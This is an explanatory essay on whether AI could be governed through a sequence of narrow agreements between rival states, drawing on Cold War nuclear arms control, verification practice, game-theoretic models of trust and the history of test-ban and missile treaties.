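# Whether a sequence of limited agreements can govern AI that is widely spread and dual-use

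## What is a limited agreement, and why is AI hard to put under one?

In arms control, states that regard each other as possible enemies cooperate over the means they might use to fight. A limited agreement is a commitment between such states that covers one narrow activity, quantity or kind of information and leaves the rest of their competition unrestricted. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of mostly narrow agreements on nuclear weapons. Some governments and researchers now hope to govern artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way through sequencing, in which states start with a narrow agreement that each side can verify and then make a wider one that the first has made possible. This is difficult because the same AI systems do civilian and military work, and because the ability to build or run them spreads quickly beyond its first holders.

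### Cooperation between rivals

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They wrote that a state's military relation with its potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", a line Michael Krepon quotes in *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Even bitter rivals want to avoid a war that neither has chosen, to lower the costs and risks of competing, and to keep any war small.

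Limited agreements do not require the parties to be friends. Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay that first appeared in 1960, gives the example of surprise attack. A government that helps its enemy guard against surprise may improve its own military position, because an enemy that is less afraid of a first strike has less reason to strike first. Arms control also does not have to mean fewer arms. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the same years, treats military preparation as a game in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss, and leaves open whether the level of armament must fall.

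Donald Brennan, another strategist in Krepon's collection, added that a control measure should reduce the hazards of existing policy by more than the risk it introduces. This test suits AI well, since an inspector who enters a data centre to count chips, for instance, may also see something worth stealing.

States also negotiate to gain an advantage over their rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three motives: disarmament, stability (limiting weapons that reward whoever strikes first) and advantage. Its example of advantage is the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the world wars. For new military technologies, Peczeli (2024) considers it virtually impossible to separate arms control from competition. An agreement on AI would therefore be poor evidence that a rivalry had eased.

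### Commitments and how states check them

Agreements differ in legal force. In American usage, a treaty is a binding international agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the Senate have consented (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). An executive agreement also binds the country but does not go to the Senate for consent. International lawyers call both treaties.

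A political commitment carries moral and political weight without legal force. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the Final Act of the Helsinki Conference as an example. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, lists a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy among such commitments. According to Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, political commitments are easier to negotiate, they avoid fights over ratification, and officials tend to think they need no rigorous checking. The drawback, he says, is that the public and the press often miss the difference between political and legally binding commitments, so states later quarrel over what they agreed to do.

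Checking whether a party keeps an agreement involves monitoring and verification. Monitoring means using satellites, inspections or data exchanges to collect information about what the other party does. Verification means judging from that information whether the party is keeping the agreement, and politicians make that judgement. Ifft explains that under the bilateral nuclear treaties, an inspection team could report an "ambiguity" but could not declare a "violation".

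The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the test that the United States has applied, under which a treaty is "effectively verifiable" if the government is confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. This test has never required perfect knowledge, so small breaches can go undetected without ruining the treaty. Large violations must be detected early enough to respond, and how early depends on how fast the technology moves.

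### Conduct, information and quantity

Limited agreements come in three kinds. In a conduct agreement, a state agrees not to do certain things with a technology that it remains free to own. IFSH's *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* summarises a proposal of this type for the United States and China by Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams, which focuses on responsible behaviour rather than military capabilities. A recent example for AI came in November 2026, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement.

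In an information agreement, each side commits to telling the other certain things. For example, they could agree to give each other advance notice of large AI training runs. Nuclear agreements offer many precedents. Under the nonproliferation treaties, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

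A quantity agreement limits how much of something a state may have, and the limit can be zero. Nonproliferation eLearning's *How to control?* lists ceilings on the number of weapon systems or their components as a common form. The nearest AI equivalent would be a ceiling on the number of advanced chips each state operates. An agreement can also limit what a system can do. One of Baker's illustrative rules would stop the training of a large model once it reached a set level on an objective benchmark of skill at offensive cyber operations.

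These kinds of agreement place different burdens on the parties. A conduct agreement leaves the capability in place, so a state can break the agreement quickly, and outsiders may learn of the breach only from its consequences. A quantity agreement limits the capability itself, but it usually includes an information agreement, because nobody can check a ceiling without a count. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, shows how much reporting a ceiling can require. In its first eleven months, the two countries exchanged more than 1,700 notifications and carried out a total of 33 inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service. An information agreement on its own restrains nobody, which is its weakness but also why it seems a plausible place to begin.

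### How a frontier model is made and run

How AI works determines what an agreement could count or forbid. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that combines those numbers with a user's input to produce an output.

Training sets a model's weights. For a language model, computers process an enormous body of text, compare the model's prediction of each next fragment of a word (a token) with the actual one, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Further rounds then adjust the weights to favour useful answers and completed tasks, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can write and run software.

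The work takes place on specialised chips, thousands of them wired together in data centres, and the computing power they supply goes by the name of compute. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Engineers estimate a training run with a rule of thumb, which holds for a model that uses all its parameters at every step:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip such as Nvidia's H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in sustained use. Ten thousand such chips would finish the run in about three and a half months.

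Running the finished model is a much smaller affair. Each token of output costs about two operations per parameter, which for this model comes to less than a trillion, a fraction of a second's work for one chip. The weights, at two bytes each, fill some 800 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200s can hold them. (Serving millions of customers at once is another matter, and takes data centres again.)

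A developer can keep a model's weights closed, run the model on its own machines and sell access over the internet. It can then log what users ask for, refuse dangerous requests and cut a customer off. It can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware may then run the model, retrain it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and pass it on, and the developer has no way to recall it.

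### One skill, two uses, many holders

AI is dual-use in an unusually strict sense because its civilian and military applications often draw on the same skill. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a program does the same work whether the user wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Governments describe AI as a means of both defence and attack. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use for hacking.

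A rule against having such a skill would also forbid its use for defence, while a rule against misusing it would depend on intentions, which inspectors cannot observe. Arms control has faced this problem with biological weapons. Ifft warns against using the word "capability" loosely, since any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the capability to make them. With AI, military and civilian uses overlap across much of the economy, so military use is hard for an outsider to distinguish and any inspection is likely to reveal more than the agreement requires.

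*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) judged broad bans on AI unlikely to succeed because AI is a general-purpose technology, but noted that rules can apply at several points: access to the underlying technology, development, production or use. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly thought that an absolute ban on military AI was probably infeasible, but that there was some room to prohibit or regulate particular uses (CNAS 2022).

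The other difficulty is diffusion, the spread of a capability by publication, copying, theft, purchase or independent work. Nuclear weapons spread slowly in part because every additional bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, made in an industrial plant. A second copy of a model's weights costs about as much as the disk that stores it. Training a frontier model, however, still requires thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months. Baker therefore analyzes only training, where verification looks relatively tractable.

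### A simple case

Suppose two rival states agree to declare to each other every training run above 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size would take ten thousand of the chips described earlier about a month. Neither state promises to train less, share its models or open its laboratories. This is mild for a limited agreement, but it still needs four things.

A limited agreement needs a unit that both sides count in the same way. Even with FLOP, which looks exact, the parties would have to settle, for example, whether two training runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the same model count as one declarable run or none.

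It also needs a way to check compliance, and confirming the runs a state declares is easier than finding undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, long used a system designed around declared facilities, which Baker records repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger system that followed has had no known major failure.

A limited agreement also needs a response to cheating. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observes that states generally enforce arms control by reciprocity, meaning that if one side stops complying, the other does too. The Congressional Research Service also lists milder responses, from a private complaint to a change in a state's own forces. Timing is a problem with an undeclared training run, because the finished model may be in use before the other side has worked out what it has seen.

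Finally, there must be few enough holders. Baker notes that states outside an agreement would have to be cautious enough, far enough behind, deterred, or otherwise blocked from harmful development. If a third country can train at the same scale, or someone has published the weights of a model that large, the two signatories may report to each other faithfully and still learn about only part of the danger.

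People who accept these requirements disagree about how to proceed. Some would start small and build up. Baker recommends an initial, incomplete verification system whose gaps states could close quickly once the political will exists, and points out that all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. Others prefer to talk without signing anything, through hotlines, expert meetings and parallel statements, which can begin at once and create no legal obligations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that non-binding instruments in general offer "flexibility".

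Advocates of a comprehensive halt want to skip the small steps. According to VOA, US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November 2026 for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Her demand applies to one legislature, and a halt among rivals would need the same four things in a stricter form. Impatience with partial measures has a long history in arms control. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, people who wanted stability tended to regard such measures as missed chances to deal with the whole problem, while supporters of disarmament were often content with what they could get. Many disarmament supporters praised the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a good first step, though it covered only land-based missiles of certain ranges and bound only two countries.

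## Why would keeping a small agreement make a larger one easier?

People who praised the 1987 missile treaty as a good first step assumed that something carries over from one agreement to the next. It might be knowledge of the rival's intentions, the prospect of further gains, or experience of running inspections together. Sequencing works only if enough carries over from an agreement modest enough for rivals to sign.

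### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, drew an early version of the idea from the arms race. He told a meeting in October 1961 that each move in the Cold War produced "a corresponding military reaction and a psychological mirror image", as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He reasoned that governments that readily answered threats in kind might answer concessions in kind too. He set out a method based on this reasoning in *An alternative to war or surrender* (1962) and called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

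In the method that Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* summarises, one state announces a small conciliatory move, then makes it without first striking a bargain. If the rival responds in kind, a larger move follows. Osgood wanted each step to carry only as much risk as the rival's response so far had justified, and he wanted the steps to be of different kinds. A state applying GRIT to AI might announce that it will publish the size of its largest military training run, publish it, and offer a visit to the data centre only if the rival also published a figure.

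Moving first can weaken a state's bargaining position. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, compares arms control with wartime diplomacy, where each side hesitates to propose talks because the enemy may read the proposal as willingness to make painful concessions. He sees a similar logic in China's use of its hotline with Washington, because the more the Americans stress the line's importance, the better Beijing can show resolve by not answering. GRIT limits what the first mover can lose, but it cannot stop a rival from taking the concession without reciprocating and asking for another.

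### When is an agreement worth keeping?

Osgood relied on a habit of responding in kind, whereas game theory gives a condition under which a purely self-interested state would keep an agreement. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. A player gets T for cheating while the other cooperates, C if both cooperate, and P if both cheat, where T > C > P. A player who cooperates while the other cheats gets the least. In a single round, each player therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

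Repetition changes this, because the other side can respond. Suppose each state cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A state that keeps the agreement receives C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

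δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

With T = 5, C = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. A state keeps the agreement if it values the next round at 60% of the present one, but breaks the agreement if that figure is 40%. A round lasts as long as the other side takes to discover a breach and respond, so slow detection has much the same effect as impatience.

If the agreement is a tenth of the size, the payoffs become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the condition is still 0.5 because the temptation to cheat and the value of future cooperation shrink by the same factor. Small size alone therefore doesn't make an agreement easier to keep, but it does limit the loss from a dishonest partner. If a betrayed state gets 0 where it would have had 1 without any agreement, it loses 1 at full scale and only 0.1 at a tenth.

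Raising the stakes over time can help sustain cooperation. The economist Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and a companion paper of 2002 examine rising stakes between partners who are unsure of each other's motives and play an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) summarises Watson as identifying circumstances in which increasing stakes play a key role in supporting cooperation. According to an earlier version of that paper, *Starting Small* (2016), one reason is that rising stakes make the future matter more, which gives impatient players more reason to cooperate.

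If every payoff grows by a factor g each round, the condition for keeping an agreement becomes δg ≥ (T − C)/(T − P). With growth of 25% a round, a state with a discount factor of only 0.4 just reaches the threshold of 0.5, although it would break an agreement of constant size. It keeps the small agreement for the sake of the larger ones to come, but only while it expects further growth. If both sides know which agreement will be the last, the impatient state will cheat on that one, and its rival, foreseeing this, has no reason to keep the one before.

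### What does a kept promise reveal?

States seldom know how much a rival values future cooperation. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, models how they might find out. In this kind of model, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, while an untrustworthy one prefers to exploit. Both will claim to be trustworthy, so other states can't tell them apart by their claims. They can tell them apart by a costly signal, a step that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to take. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He uses it to discuss the reassurance strategies of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at the end of the Cold War.

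In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on laboratory subjects and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is some evidence that people reason this way, though laboratory subjects risk far less than governments do.

How much a state learns from a kept promise follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a state starts with even odds that its rival is trustworthy, and suppose that a trustworthy rival always keeps its word. After the rival has kept a promise, the probability that it is trustworthy is

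0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q)

where q is the chance that an opportunist would have kept the promise too. A cheap promise, such as staffing a hotline, might have a q of 80%. Keeping it raises the estimate from 50% to 0.5/0.9, or 56%. If the promise is costly, such as opening military data centres to inspectors, an opportunist might keep it only 20% of the time, and compliance raises the estimate to 0.5/0.6, or 83%.

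A series of promises that are easy to keep can substitute for one that is hard to keep if an opportunist decides afresh each time whether to cheat. In that case, seven kept in a row would also bring the estimate to about 83%. But an opportunist who is waiting for a bigger prize will keep all seven for the same reason, so the later ones provide almost no new evidence.

Weak inspection makes a clean record less informative by just as much. Suppose the opportunist again cheats on the demanding promise 80% of the time, but inspectors catch only a quarter of the breaches. Its record is then clean 80% of the time, the 20% when it complies plus the 60% when it cheats unnoticed, and a clean record again raises the estimate only to 56%. A clean record under a demanding agreement with poor inspection can thus be no more informative than one under a trivial agreement with perfect inspection.

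### How small should the first step be?

Whether 56% or 83% is enough depends on the next agreement. Suppose a state would gain 20 from the larger agreement if the rival kept it and lose 60 if the rival cheated. Signing is worthwhile on average only if the state thinks the rival is at least 60/(20 + 60), or 75%, likely to keep it. The 83% estimate, which follows a promise that required a large sacrifice, is high enough, but even odds and the 56% estimate that follows a promise requiring little sacrifice are too low.

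A pilot agreement can then be worth signing even if the state expects to lose from it on its own. Suppose the pilot is a tenth the size of the full agreement, so that the state gains 2 if the rival complies and loses 6 if it cheats, and inspectors catch every breach. If the rival is equally likely to be reliable or an opportunist, and an opportunist complies with the pilot a fifth of the time, the rival keeps the pilot with a probability of 60%, and the state loses 1.2 on average. A clean record raises the state's estimate that the rival is reliable to 83%, at which the larger agreement is worth 6.7 on average. Since the state has a 60% chance of reaching that stage, the larger agreement adds 4 to the expected value of the sequence, for a total gain of 2.8. If the pilot were half the size of the full agreement, the average loss in the first stage would be 6, and the sequence would not be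 worth starting.

This calculation favours ever smaller pilots only because it assumes the opportunist behaves the same way whatever the pilot's size. But the less an opportunist can gain from cheating on the pilot, the more reason it has to behave well and wait.

Andreoni and colleagues studied this trade-off in an experiment. Pairs of anonymous subjects played a prisoner's dilemma twice, with a fixed sum at stake across the two rounds. In the original sessions, which produced 1,100 pairings, a computer chose how to divide the sum between the rounds. In later sessions, each subject proposed a division and the computer picked one of the two proposals. In both versions, pairs earned the most when they played for roughly a third of the sum in the first round and the rest in the second.

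In the underlying theory, the best first step is small but not tiny. Some players who would cheat in a single game cooperate in the first round so that others will think they are cooperative. Moving money from the first round to the second makes the first safer, but it also leads more of these players to cooperate at first and gives them more to gain by cheating later. If the first-round stakes are too small, moves in that round convey no information and become what Andreoni and colleagues, in the earlier version, call "cheap talk".

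When the division was close to the best one, subjects also earned more if one of them had proposed it than if the computer had imposed it. Proposing sensible terms may signal a willingness to cooperate, which would favour agreements rivals draft themselves. But the subjects saw each other's moves immediately and with certainty, and they knew that the second round was the last. States deciding whether to limit AI would lack both of these advantages.

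Starting small can also help with an agreement to share information, where the danger is how the other side will use what it learns. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) models a player who repeatedly reports to another without knowing how far their interests conflict. If the potential conflict is large, the stakes rise over time in the best equilibria of the kind the paper considers. Two rival governments might therefore start with figures that reveal little, such as the number of large training runs in a year, and leave chip locations for later.

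### Inspectors, commissions and companies

Egel and Vaynman (2021) doubt that trust matters so much. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, they point out that states often negotiate without trusting the other side to comply, and they argue that each side needs only to think the other sees a benefit in cooperating. A first agreement could still help in more practical ways.

Inspectors learn from carrying out inspections. Egel and Vaynman describe joint experiments from which the United States and the Soviet Union drew new conclusions about what their instruments for monitoring nuclear tests could do. Better instruments also make a later clean record more informative. If inspectors in the example above caught three quarters of the breaches instead of one quarter, a clean record would raise the estimate to 71% rather than 56%.

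An agreement can also create an institution for later agreements to use. Beginning with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, American and Soviet negotiators set up joint commissions where officials could work through compliance problems. These commissions address a weakness of the repeated game, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. Real monitoring produces false alarms, and if states ended cooperation over each one, they would soon have no agreements left. A commission lets them ask what happened before they retaliate.

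Companies may also acquire a stake in an agreement. A chip maker that had redesigned its products to suit one, for example, would have reason to lobby against abandoning it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* analyses firms under intense competitive pressure that make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. If the changes are costly enough, well-meaning leaders can reveal their intentions simply by saying that they will cooperate. But domestic politics can also work against the next step. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American arms control agreement that no significant faction in Congress would oppose.

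### Do states promise only what they would have done anyway?

States keep most of their treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this record but reject the conclusion that optimists draw from it. They compare the optimists to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts after the board has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they expect someone to break.

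Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with 100% tariffs agree to cut them. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits.

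This undermines the simple picture in which all payoffs grow together as agreements scale up. Suppose a deeper agreement raises the payoff from mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 and the payoff from cheating from 5 to 9, while mutual defection still brings 1. The discount factor needed to sustain cooperation then rises from 0.5 to 0.625. A state whose discount factor stayed at 0.55 would keep the first agreement and break the second.

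Some of the evidence comes from arms control. The SALT II treaty of 1979 let both sides' total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%, roughly as they had already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and it was broken more than any other arms control agreement.

Downs and colleagues argue against what they call the managerial school. Its leading members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, trace most breaches to ambiguous terms, limited capacity or changed circumstances, and prefer consultation to punishment. They also argue that a high probability of discovery deters cheating even without sanctions, because a state expects to gain less from a breach that others will notice. This argument holds when a state must cheat secretly to benefit, but it is less convincing when a state could benefit from an open breach before others had time to respond.

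Some deeper agreements also need explaining. Downs and colleagues concede that the 1987 missile treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the START treaty required substantial cuts with no provision for enforcement. They add that one would measure those cuts against the behaviour of the Soviet system, which no longer existed when they wrote, so the treaties may have been shallower than they look.

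Egel and Vaynman challenge the view that states sign only agreements they already plan to comply with, and argue that cheating need not prevent later agreements. Washington and Moscow concluded both the 1987 treaty and START I after Soviet violations of earlier agreements, which Moscow addressed only in 1989. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that a single breach would end the process, but it also weakens the theory that compliance builds the trust for the next agreement, since these agreements followed incomplete compliance.

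Regulation in other fields has sometimes become both stricter and more effective. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit many times over. Governments then began to require tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school attributes this to greater transparency. Downs and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, since a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. They found a similar pattern in trade, where governments that agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the Uruguay Round also made retaliation against violators more automatic. A state planning a second AI agreement would therefore need to plan stronger penalties too, however well states had complied with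 the first.

### Substitutes and cover

A small agreement may also make a larger one harder to reach. Weisiger argues that leaders take arms control seriously when they fear the consequences of having none, and that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to convince Cold War leaders of the danger. If that is right, a modest agreement that calms the public could remove the pressure for the next one. Downs and colleagues describe an environmental case, the Mediterranean Plan, in which negotiators reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased.

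A state can also use its compliance with an agreement to hide that it is still racing. In the interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles but allowed more submarine-launched missiles and better missiles of both kinds. Similarly, a state that has to declare only AI training runs above 10^25 FLOP can assign its best engineers to get more capability out of smaller runs and still have a record of full compliance.

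An agreement leaves the other side worse off only if that side relaxes its guard more than the terms justify. The danger is greatest when politicians present a declaration of training runs as proof that the race has slowed. A first agreement that restricted something both sides were about to build would give an opportunist less cover, because signing would mean giving something up. That sacrifice would also make the agreement harder to negotiate.

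## Did small agreements lead to larger ones in arms control?

Nuclear testing provides the longest sequence of agreements for checking the theory: a partial ban in 1963, a limit on the size of tests in 1974 and a complete ban in 1996. Each covered more than the one before, but their order alone does not show that one led to the next. Better evidence would be something that can be traced from one treaty to the next, such as an instrument, an institution or a leader's changed view of the rival.

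### Nuclear tests from the atmosphere to underground

In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. Each could verify the others' compliance from outside their territory. Underground tests remained legal because the two superpowers could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept two or three. The treaty's stated goal was a complete ban, but it also ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

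The next limit came eleven years later, when Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty at their July 1974 summit. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) write in *The Politics of Verification* that the two leaders wanted quick evidence of success because a deal on missiles was out of reach. The treaty capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150. The cap did not take effect until 1976. In the interval, the United States tested warheads with yields two to seven times the coming limit, and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing much the same.

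Opponents of the large treaty could then use the small one against it. President Carter, who wanted a complete ban, withdrew the threshold treaty from the Senate because these opponents might have attached conditions that ruled out anything further. Presidents Reagan and Bush, who opposed more restrictions, called ratification an essential first step but wanted better verification before ratifying. A government can therefore favour a step-by-step approach even if it opposes the final goal.

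### How large was the explosion?

The argument in the 1980s was about whether Soviet tests exceeded 150 kilotons. Stations around the world easily detected explosions of that size, but estimating their yield was harder. Seismologists read a magnitude M from the waves that reach distant stations and convert it into a yield q, in kilotons, with a formula of this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

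They derive A and B from explosions of known yield. The Americans had used their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there, and the bias correction allows for this difference.

Suppose B is 0.75 and the rock in Kazakhstan adds 0.3 to the magnitude. Without a correction, a 150-kiloton test looks like about 380 kilotons. With half the proper correction, it looks like about 240. Real errors could be as large. When the Americans applied the Nevada formula to their own 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

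In 1977, the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that estimates of Soviet test yields needed a correction for geology, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the treaty's limit looked like violations. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the breaches as fact and blamed the treaty's lack of verification guarantees. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) traced the accusations to the neglected geology.

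The measurements were also imprecise. American officials said that their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a state planning a 300-kiloton test could not know in advance whether the measurement would be too high or too low, and it would have had less than one chance in 40 of a reading at or below the 150-kiloton limit. If the errors were independent, the chance of three such tests all reading at or below the limit would have been about one in 64,000.

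Scatter also shrinks when seismologists combine different kinds of wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

Averaging two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and averaging three reduces it to about 1.5. Averaging cannot remove the geological bias, which shifts every reading in the same direction. Correcting that bias requires setting off an explosion of known yield at the site.

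### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred to measure yields with CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The administration claimed accuracy to within a factor of 1.3. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a one-metre error in the distance could shift the estimate by about 50 kilotons. They add that seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX at a calibrated site, as the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988.

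In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, in Nevada and Kazakhstan respectively. Press reports put the CORRTEX readings for the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. American officials replied that the test had clearly been below the limit, as Soviet officials had been saying about their own tests for a decade. The Americans may well have been right, since a reading slightly over the limit is normal for a test just under it.

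The experiment measured an explosion on Soviet soil, and the two governments also exchanged data on five past Soviet tests. In 1989, a Soviet journal published the yields of many more. A station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust from four of these tests, and its readings agreed with the published yields to within 30%. The Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" in February 1990. A new protocol allowed each side to measure the other's larger tests on site, and in September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification.

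Calibration settled the technical question, but van der Vink and Paine believe it had mostly served as a pretext. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned against testing, so he was not neutral. But they also cite someone from the other side of the argument, Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post. He wrote in 1988 that officials hostile to a ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. The method works only where the host has announced a test and drilled a hole beside it, so it can't catch secret tests, and working on it took time away from pursuing a complete ban.

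### Why did testing stop?

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty took effect that December. The treaty's inspection rules, which had taken most of a decade to negotiate, therefore never applied to a Soviet test.

Events inside the Soviet Union did more to end testing than the treaty did. Two underground tests leaked radioactive gas in February 1989, and a protest movement in Kazakhstan demanded that the test site close, which it did in 1991. Gorbachev announced a one-year moratorium that October, France joined in April 1992, and Congress imposed an American one that autumn. These moratoriums resemble Osgood's exchange of unilateral concessions. Gorbachev had also halted testing for 19 months from August 1985, but the political climate was different then, and Reagan declined to join.

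The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty followed in 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 listed countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at* (2026) reports that nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. In late 2025, Washington and Moscow both threatened to resume testing. States have nevertheless carried out fewer than a dozen tests in three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed the treaty, are known to have tested since it opened for signature.

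The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but these also cannot begin until it enters into force. In November 2026, nearly 250 experts took 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia to practise looking for signs of a nuclear explosion (Africanews, *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires*, 2026). It was the third such exercise in thirty years.

### How missile inspection deepened and then lapsed

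In *No Losers*, Perkovich traces strategic arms control to a secret letter of January 1967. President Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that if both countries built missile defences and then more missiles to overcome them, they would incur "colossal costs" and be no safer. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led in 1972 to a treaty restricting missile defences and an interim agreement freezing the number of missile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance by satellite, without on-site inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

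These agreements did not create momentum for deeper cuts. Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes a backlash in the United States, where critics argued that Moscow was using the agreements to make the West complacent while building a nuclear lead. The Senate never approved SALT II, and the 1980 election brought in officials who wanted superior forces instead. Perkovich observes that military leaders and members of Congress usually want money for other weapons in return for supporting an agreement. In 1972, Senator Stuart Symington complained that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag" Congress into heavy additional arms spending.

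The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began as a 1981 proposal to eliminate the missiles altogether. Richard Perle, a hawkish Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to make the proposal, partly because an administration that appeared to pursue arms control could more easily get money for new weapons. Gorbachev surprised Washington by agreeing six years later.

The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile bases, and some inspectors stayed for years outside one missile plant in each country. START I, signed in 1991, extended inspection to long-range missiles and bombers and limited each side to 6,000 warheads by the treaty's counting rules. New START, which took effect in 2011, set the limit at 1,550 and let inspectors choose a deployed missile and count the warheads actually on it.

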